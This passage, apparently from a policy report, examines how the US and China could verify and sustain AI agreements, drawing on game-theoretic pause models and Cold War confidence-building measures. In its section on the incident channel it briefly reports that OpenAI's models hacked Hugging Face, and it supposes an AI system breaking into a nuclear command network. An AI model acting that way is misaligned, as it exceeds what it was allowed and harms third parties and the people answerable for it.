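By this standard, Cankaya's device does fairly well because Borland receives a copy of every hash that leaves the building and can confirm that nothing else went with it. A raw power reading does worse because it shows when the chips are busy. A sealed meter could report only whether the pattern looked suspicious, but Borland would then have to trust the meter. It is hardest to limit what information gets out when inspectors walk through the building.

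Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks but did not test a whole system against a hostile state. He also accepts that no treaty can control what intelligence agencies infer from satellites and other sources. He thinks filterability would slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

His example from nuclear history shows how the cycle can stop an agreement. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each government's figure reflected how much doubt it was willing to accept and didn't follow directly from the science. The two governments later settled for a limited test ban. Similarly, a dispute over access to data centres might lead to a narrower agreement,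 perhaps one that covers only the largest sites, rather than to none.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, are more hopeful. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in late November, they argue that verification could expand what the two countries can agree on. They divide the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they consider complementary. They caution that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

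Daley's article and the Safe AI Forum report differ mainly in emphasis. Daley worries that each improvement in verification will prompt new demands, while Shih and colleagues think that having more methods makes more agreements possible. Both could be right, depending on the method. A device that reports only whether a training run is within the limit gives negotiators a new option, but a sensor that also reveals other information may only give the inspected country another reason to refuse. Both works recommend that the two countries develop and test the technology together.

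### What has been tested?

| Technique | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| **Tracing chips to their owners** | Done for most leading chips from outside, but without anyone trying to mislead the investigators in a treaty dispute |
| **Searching with satellites** | Worked for large sites in one small public study |
| **Inspecting data centres** | Uses familiar methods from other treaties |
| **Measuring power** | Measured on single chips; simulated for a whole data centre |
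| **Recording traffic as hashes** | Detailed design for a device that nobody has built |
| **Repeating work in a shared data centre** | Proposal; the shared data centre doesn't exist |
| **Chips that report on themselves** | Basic security features are on sale; versions that rival states could trust are proposals |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Long experience in other fields, with uneven results |

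The methods that inspectors could use soonest are thus the most intrusive or the least certain, and the more discreet ones need the most work. Research is growing, and in May 2026 *AViD Workshop 2026* brought together over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how to prove claims about AI systems. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The American think tank IFP recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

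Before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty existed, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the treaty later included many of its ideas. Daley thinks a similar effort for AI would have to work in short cycles, because chips and models change too quickly for a project of that length. It could begin with unofficial exercises in which engineers from each country try to cheat the other's equipment and learn secrets from it.

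## How long can a limit hold while the technology improves and spreads?

A limit on AI development may hold for only a year or two if the parties keep adding chips. Even if both sides obey it at first, a state that starts cheating in the second year will have far more computing capacity than when it signed, so it will need less time to overtake its rival. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model, and states outside the agreement continue their own work.

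### A pause with a clock

Gan models a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower. Both stop the research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research and keep installing chips, so their compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research.

The follower starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion accounts for 81 percent of its progress at first, but slows as the gap closes because less remains to copy. A follower that cheated on the first day would therefore need 12 months, not six, to catch up with a leader that had stopped advancing.

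If the follower waited a year before cheating, the gap between the two countries' AI would be the same, but the follower would have four times the compute and would catch up in 8.6 months. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months. Gan treats this catch-up time as the leader's response window, w.

Monitoring produces evidence of cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). If one arrives in time, the leader restarts its own programme and both countries race. If none does, the cheater collects the full payoff from cheating alone. An agreement can hold only if it meets two conditions:

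- **Monitoring deters cheating:** m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]
- **Both countries still gain:** ηm ≤ C − R, where η is what each pays for a rate of one finding a month

With the payoffs from Gan's Prisoner's Dilemma (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6), ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Over a 12-month window, the countries need 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. That is just enough, because a cheater with a 32 percent chance of getting 1.0 and a 68 percent chance of getting 3.2 would average 2.5, the same as it would get by complying.

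Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The agreement fails earlier, at month 18.9, when the window drops below 6.9 months.

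Even while the agreement holds, it offers limited protection. A country that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for would have only a 49 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

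### What gives an agreement more time?

| Change to Gan's example | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|
| No change | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

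With cheaper monitoring, the agreement lasts until so little of the pause remains that a cheater could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

Gan supposes that shared safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of cooperating to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting, and both countries are willing to give up more to prevent it.

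An agreement between similar rivals can't hold as long. A follower with the leader's compute that is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, so at Gan's monitoring cost the agreement can't begin. If the countries are equally capable too, a cheater takes the lead at once, and how long the agreement can hold depends on how large a lead is decisive. It can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it never starts if six months are enough.

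### How reliable are the dates?

The dates depend on invented payoffs, and some changes to those payoffs shift the dates a great deal. In the main example, each country expects half of the strategic control that a race would decide. If the leader expected 60 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would fail at month 2.9.

An agreement can fail because racing is too dangerous. Gan also tests the risks produced by the underlying model of AI development, in which racing from the start ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart isn't credible, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1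 to month 10.4.

The monitoring cost covers only resources such as staff and equipment, not the transparency-security trade-off. In the main example, the agreement can't start if η is above 47, so a security cost about three-quarters as large as the resource cost would be enough to prevent it.

Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive, even if the lead is temporary. If the follower in the model cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for the full 36 months, the follower overtakes it. But the leader then restarts with its larger stock of chips and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The short windows therefore matter only if a country could use a brief lead straight away, for example to disable its rival's data centres. If the aim is to finish first, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

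Compute may also be growing more slowly than Gan assumes. According to Epoch AI, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, compared with fourfold in the model. At that rate, Gan's formula gives almost 17 months instead of 12.4 for equal rivals with a decisive lead of 12 months. However, Epoch AI also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because newer hardware suits them better. If agents do much of the research, Gan's assumption may be about right.

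Gan's model leaves out false alarms, which would make monitoring less useful, and repeated renewals, which could discourage cheating as in the repeated arming game. The model is better evidence that a pause weakens as compute grows than that the pause would fail in any particular month.

### Better algorithms undermine a compute threshold

A compute threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers measure this gain in efficiency. If an old method needs three times as much compute as a new one to reach the same capability, the gain is threefold.

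*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates, in which the compute needed halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei and another, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns running models rather than training them.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. The average efficiency gain is about 60 times a year, although this depends on subjective weights, and the median is 16 times. A state trying to stay below a threshold would copy the most efficient methods it could find, so this measure is more relevant to a treaty.

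Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and an agreement bans training runs above 10^25. The table shows when training such a model would fall below the threshold, and when 16 H100 chips could do it in a year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let no one keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

| Efficiency gain per year | Falls below the threshold after | Possible on 16 chips after |
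|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 22 months | 5 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.5 years |

Small hidden projects may not benefit this much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency gains depend on scale. An earlier study estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold over a decade, but for training runs of 10^16 FLOP the improvement could be as little as 20-fold. However, an H100 can do that much computation in 25 seconds, so the result is little help in estimating the gains for a cluster of chips that runs for months.

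Know-how may be a bigger obstacle. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period studied, while some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A secret team without the best developers' methods might therefore need far more chips than the table suggests. But it could steal those methods or hire people who know them.

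A training threshold also doesn't limit the computing power a model uses after training. Some models become more capable when they run for longer on each problem, so a model trained within the limit may still be dangerous if its owner has enough chips to run it this way.

### Outsiders and downloadable models

Anyone can copy and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that training produced. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

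If these gaps persist, governments will have only a few months between the release of a dangerous closed model and the appearance of a similar one that anyone can download. They may get more warning if companies test models long before releasing them.

Restricting training does nothing about models that already exist. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive, and a government could not prove it had deleted every copy. Barnett, who works at MIRI and supports preparing for a halt, therefore argues that an agreement must take effect before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model.

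The short lag also matters for an agreement between the United States and China. If China is three months behind, has a quarter of America's compute and relies only on its own research, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of 4.8 months. That is too short for an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost but long enough if monitoring costs half as much. The three-month figure may understate the American lead, because public rankings leave out unreleased models.

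Other countries are further behind but could still become a problem. Barnett points out that most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly and smugglers leave few records. Some governments might also stockpile chips if they expected a ban. A two-country pause would give outsiders fewer new ideas to copy, and the two governments could restrict their own companies' open-weight releases. But the pause would not stop a third country with enough chips from catching up through its own research.

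### Comparing the remedies

One option is to keep lowering the threshold. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3.5 each year, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 after 22 months. Each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary companies under the rules, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites that satellites can't reliably detect. Barnett warns that the approach would probably fail altogether if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

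States could slow this decline by restricting research on more efficient training. Barnett thinks they would have to if they wanted restraint to last more than a few months. Such restrictions would be harder to police once AI systems could do the research themselves.

**Capping the number of chips** is the most direct way to slow the compute growth that shrinks the response window in Gan's model. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the agreement between equal rivals could last about 22 months instead of 12.4. If compute stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking.

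A cap could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. But the model assumes AI can't set off an explosion of software progress without more chips. A cap would also make AI services scarcer and more expensive, so companies and their customers would have strong reasons to oppose it.

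Setting dates for regular reviews lets the parties tighten monitoring as cheaters need less time to overtake the leader. In Gan's example, a promise to detect cheating within ten months is enough on the first day. A year later, a cheater would need only 8.6 months to overtake the leader, so it could succeed before the inspectors' ten-month deadline.

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains why states write such flexibility into treaties. In her model, states don't know at first how an agreement will divide the gains, but they learn from experience. The greater their uncertainty, the more they benefit from a short agreement they can renegotiate. Renegotiation is less useful if outside events make it hard to tell how the agreement itself is working.

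Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. The parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. An AI agreement would need its first review much sooner, and secret progress would make it harder for governments to learn who was benefiting. Governments could also use each review to demand better terms or leave.

**A planned end date can remove the temptation to cheat late in an agreement.** If Gan's pause lasted about 25 months instead of 36, then by the time monitoring became too expensive, a cheater would have too little time left to overtake the leader. It might still gain a smaller head start, which Gan's game doesn't account for. A short agreement may also be easier to negotiate, since patient governments bargain harder over terms that will last.

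The danger comes when the pause ends and companies can use all the chips they have accumulated. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that a developer would then pass later milestones faster than if it had never paused. In the model, this can reduce the total risk, because the developer spends less time at each dangerous stage. But the pause has to begin early, before month 12.8 in the example, and the danger of each advance must rise no more than in proportion to its speed. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, a pause in which developers learn little could leave the world worse off.

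Bringing in more countries leaves fewer places to train a forbidden model. Barnett thinks the United States and China could each recruit their allies, but that this would become harder if AI development spread to more countries or if fewer countries sided clearly with either power. Since a few companies still make nearly all advanced chips, members could supply chips to countries that accept monitoring and withhold them from those that refuse. However, each new member is another government that the agreement has to satisfy.

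### Would "Plan A" last?

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that combines several of these remedies in a proposal called Plan A. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the plan works. The two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that the other's auditors can inspect. Before the pause, both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

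Plan A doesn't depend on the deal lasting forever. Its supporters expect political tensions to end it eventually, much as Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. They also expect hidden projects to advance and better technology to let a university train dangerous AI. The parties should therefore use the time to learn how to make AI safe, and finish within a decade or two.

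A five-year pause looks very long by Gan's standard. Plan A would also let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so the rivals might be nearly equal by 2035. If compute kept doubling every six months and a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed progress, then after four years the response window would shrink to about one month, and deterrence would require more than 11 times as much monitoring as at the start.

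Gan assumes, however, that a cheater can use its country's growing stock of compute in secret. Under Plan A, most of that stock would be in data centres with foreign auditors, so a state would have to deceive them or throw them out. Throwing them out would alert the other side immediately, but the other side might not be able to respond within a month. The AI Futures Project wants each side to be able to destroy the other's compute. This could be fast enough, but it carries the same risk of war as other threats of sabotage.

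Hidden chips are harder to deal with. The project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of today's roughly 20 million leading chips would be about 300,000. If these were as fast as H100s and could work together, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a day.

The forecasters nevertheless estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, far longer than the 12 months Gan's follower needs, even though the follower's own research is equivalent to using only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. One reason is that Gan's follower only has to catch up with a paused leader that is six months ahead, and does much of this by copying, while the hidden project has to go far beyond what everyone else has.

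Plan A would make copying easier because it requires all AI research to be public. Publication would help other governments understand what each project was doing and leave companies with fewer secrets to race for, but a hidden project could use the same research. While the public frontier keeps advancing, this may only help the hidden project keep up. Once the frontier stops in 2035, the hidden project could use everything published by then to work towards a lead, and the pause would be safe only if the decade-long estimate holds.

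## What can rivals agree on when little can be checked?

Rivals can keep an agreement with little verification if cheating would gain them little, if everyone would see it, or if both sides want the same thing. Suppose that in the repeated arming game mutual restraint is worth 3 a year to each state (C), mutual arming is worth 1 (R), and the yearly discount factor (δ) is 0.9. If cheating undetected is worth 5 a year (T), a state will comply only if cheating would be discovered within about six and a half years. If T is 3.2, cheating can stay hidden for almost 23 years and the state still does better by complying. Instant detection deters cheating whatever T is, provided the victim can still respond. In a Stag Hunt, where each side prefers mutual restraint to cheating, they need only trust each other to comply.

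Most agreements of this kind regulate behaviour or exchange information. They do little to slow an arms race, but they can make an accident less likely to turn into a war.

### Warships that kept colliding

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and some captains steered at the other side's ships to force them to turn away. In May 1967, the US destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

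The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea in May 1972. A ship watching another has to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each side announces exercises that could endanger shipping, normally three to five days ahead. Complaints go through naval attachés, and officers from the two navies meet every year to discuss them. The agreement doesn't limit the number of ships, set a minimum distance or cover submerged submarines.

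It needed no inspectors because the crew of a ship that is nearly hit can photograph the incident. A captain also gains very little by cutting across a destroyer's bow, and may lose his own ship.

American naval officials reported far fewer serious incidents afterwards, but relations were improving in 1972 anyway, so the early decline is weak evidence that the agreement worked. The annual meetings are stronger evidence, because they continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other cooperation stopped. The best-known failure came in February 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. The Americans were asserting a right to pass through waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own, and the agreement covered only the high seas. Moscow also had more to gain from a confrontation there than from an ordinary contest over which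 ship would give way.

### Satellites blown to pieces

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. In April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. More than 30 other countries have since made the same promise.

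Talks on an anti-satellite treaty had failed repeatedly because so many spacecraft can double as weapons. The pledge avoids this difficulty because it prohibits only an event that many countries can see on their radars. Countries also give up little by making it, because their armed forces can still build the missiles and fire them at an empty point in space, and debris from a prohibited test would endanger the tester's own satellites.

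No country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after the American pledge, but countries had done so only four times in the previous 15 years. At that rate, there was a 45 percent chance of three years without another case even if no one had made a pledge. Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites this way, only the United States made the pledge, so it has so far mostly bound countries that weren't planning a test. Russia and China voted against a UN resolution in December 2022 that called on all states to make the same pledge, and India abstained.

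### Hotlines and launch notices

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the US government needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963, the US and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line. They chose written messages because these are easier to translate and leave time to think.

During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the US and Soviet governments exchanged about 20 messages over their hotline. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, apparently by mistake, President Johnson told the Soviet leadership that the US aircraft heading towards it were only going to investigate. Nobody can show that the Soviet Union would otherwise have misread the flights, but the message addressed a real danger with very little effort.

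Since 1988, the two countries have also promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the launch and impact areas. A state gains little by hiding a test that the other side's satellites will detect, and an unannounced launch could cause a panic. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would continue to give these notices.

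A notice helps only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a large rocket rise off Norway, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. The rocket was scientific, and Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews.

China has no such standing agreement with the United States, though it has had one with Russia since 2009. China gave Washington some notice of a missile test over the Pacific in 2024. It carried out another test in July 2026, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) connects that test with continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its nuclear forces. Notice of a launch can prevent alarm about that launch, but it can't resolve this uncertainty.

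### Which AI agreements are similar?

| Possible agreement | What a state gains by breaking it | Would its rival notice? |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe distances for uncrewed ships and aircraft** | Little in peacetime | Usually, because its own forces are there |
| **Human control over nuclear launch** | Little, unless it fears losing its leaders in a first strike | No |
| **Warnings about AI accidents** | It avoids embarrassment and hides its progress | Often only if the accident reaches its own networks |
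| **Cooperation against misuse by terrorists** | Little, unless it supports the group | Sometimes |
| **A limit on training runs** | Possibly a decisive lead | Not reliably |

Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft are closest to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed such rules in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). The main difference is that a navy can discipline a reckless captain, but a government may not know why its autonomous ship turned the wrong way.

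Misuse by terrorists and criminals is another promising subject, because neither the United States nor China wants them to have the technology. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation between the two countries, and suggests starting with AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. But to cooperate against hackers, each government would have to discuss weaknesses in its own networks with a government it suspects of hacking them.

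### What the United States and China announced

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The Americans kept their chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

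President Trump and President Xi adopted the idea at their Washington summit later that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers it in three sentences. The two countries would establish an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Separately, their armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House version is much the same but calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

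Bessent suggested that either side could promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Neither government has publicly specified what it must report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. By mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

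Private companies own most of those models, so a government can report only what it learns from the companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. If the victim had been a Chinese company, OpenAI would have had to tell Washington before Washington could tell Beijing. The announcement doesn't require either disclosure.

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing tests might be useful even if neither side uses the alert channel. But Trump's own commitment is doubtful. On the morning of his September summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking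 AI guardrails* (2026). The leaders' talks in Shenzhen in November produced broad language about human control, but no public definition of an incident.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose filling the gaps with a standing body that would agree on definitions, share routine information, set notification procedures and review each incident. Technical officials and company representatives would take part. The reviews matter because they would give both sides a regular occasion to ask why a warning came late, as the two navies could at their annual meetings.

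### Lonergan's assessment

Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the security scholar Erica Lonergan (2026) assessed the plan in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* as a confidence-building measure. Such a measure succeeds if it makes the rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. She argues that the plan is not arms control, because it would neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of power, and it has no verification or enforcement.

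By that standard, Lonergan sees some common ground. Both governments worry about AI systems influencing decisions on nuclear weapons, and in a 2021 official paper China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". But both also expect AI to bring large military advantages, and China regards it as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule and to international security. Lonergan thinks the Cold War offers some guidance, although today's rivalry and the nature of AI create new difficulties and opportunities.

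Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also warns against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and calls even agreed red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations too ambitious for the next phase. That caution is probably right for the alert channel, which either side might abandon if the other used it to press for limits. The paper does not say where the two governments would discuss limits instead.

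### A declaration that the main rivals haven't joined

In February 2023, the United States introduced a voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its supporters promise to review the legality of AI weapons, test them throughout their service, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that provision before other countries signed up in November 2023.

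By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China, Russia and India had not. The declaration may help allies adopt similar standards, and most armed forces have their own reasons to want weapons they can switch off. But it does nothing to reassure the United States and China about each other.

### False comfort

A promise that nobody can check may lead a government to lower its guard. In September 2015, President Obama and President Xi promised that their governments would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese attacks on American firms around that time, but the decline had begun earlier. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

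Leaders can also lie over a hotline. When President Carter used the US-Soviet hotline to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, though Soviet forces had just killed that government's leader.

The same could happen after an AI incident. Suppose one of Borland's AI systems breaks into Arland's nuclear command network, and Arland thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Borland ordered it. Borland says it was an accident. It would say so in 90 percent of real accidents but also in 80 percent of deliberate attacks, so the denial lowers Arland's estimate only to 28 percent.

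An early warning would be much more convincing. If Borland would report half of its accidents before Arland noticed them, but would give such a warning in only 5 percent of attacks, a warning would lower Arland's estimate of the chance of an attack to about 4 percent. The second figure is low because attackers seldom want to alert their victims. A warning that included instructions for shutting the system out would be more convincing still. The channel will therefore be most useful if both sides report quickly, but quick reports also reveal the most about the sender's unreleased models. Governments will have to weigh that loss of secrecy, as laboratories do in the models of disclosure.

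A broken promise does the most harm to a state that gave something up because of it. The US Navy did not disarm its ships after 1972, so it would have lost little if the Soviet Union had ignored the rules. Arland can likewise accept Borland's warnings and keep defending its networks.

### Lines that nobody answers

China has often failed to respond in a crisis. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that a crisis line had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

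Silence on a crisis line can be deliberate. Weisiger has argued that it lets China show resolve, and Chinese officials have compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage a speeding driver. Silence can also reflect a system in which few officials are allowed to speak before the top leaders have settled a position.

Godek and Elmgren reply that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if its meetings are regular, its scope is narrow and both sides find it useful. Their model is the maritime consultation agreement that the two armed forces have had since 1998. But China suspended its meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. A written alert would still be easier to handle than a telephone call, because junior staff could receive it without negotiating.

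A message that gets through may still be misread. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Agreeing in advance on what certain messages mean would reduce this risk, though a government that expects deception may still assume the worst.

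### Do small agreements prepare larger ones?

Supporters of modest steps often hope these will lead to stronger agreements. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, write that such measures can "start small" and grow into formal rules, an approach they consider especially useful when trust is low. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should begin with limited agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments.

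Europe offers the best historical support. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops, with no inspections. In 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and gave each other a right to inspect. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe then limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. The early notices gave officials a list of activities to argue about and a forum for strengthening the rules. But the Soviet Union accepted inspections only after Gorbachev's government had overruled its generals, so the notices don't fully explain the later agreements.

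Other cases are less encouraging. The hotline preceded the limited nuclear test ban by less than two months, but the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Washington and Moscow a reason to want both. The incidents-at-sea agreement led to a few more rules of conduct but never to a cap on warships, partly because the US Navy didn't want one. American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998, while both countries have expanded their forces in the Pacific.

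Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* acknowledges that existing contacts have not calmed the rivalry. It suggests that unilateral gestures requiring little sacrifice could draw similar ones in return. The US anti-satellite pledge began as such a gesture, and America's allies copied it, but Russia and China did not.

Small agreements seem to lead to larger ones when both sides already want a limit but lack the procedures or confidence to agree on one. Even then, it can take a long time. Europe took 11 years to move from voluntary notices to compulsory inspections, and the largest AI models may not need conspicuous data centres for that long. Governments that want to limit training would therefore have to start developing inspections now, alongside the alert channel.

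## Why do governments refuse or abandon agreements that could be verified?

Governments refuse verifiable agreements when people whose support they need dislike the limit itself or demand more certainty than inspections can give. They abandon agreements when a war or a new leader changes what they want. Better monitoring equipment may make little difference in either case.

### Three inspections or seven

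In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to monitor a ban on all nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate.

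Within months, new American data suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Soviet negotiators called the data a diversion. They were right to doubt the figures, because US Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The work was so secret that the error went unnoticed for several years.

American officials kept changing their minds about how many inspections they needed. In June 1959, they discussed 100 a year, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission thought even that was slightly too few. In the early 1960s, the usual figure was 20, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Washington later cut its demand to ten and finally to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or five if the two sides could agree on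 how to conduct the inspections.

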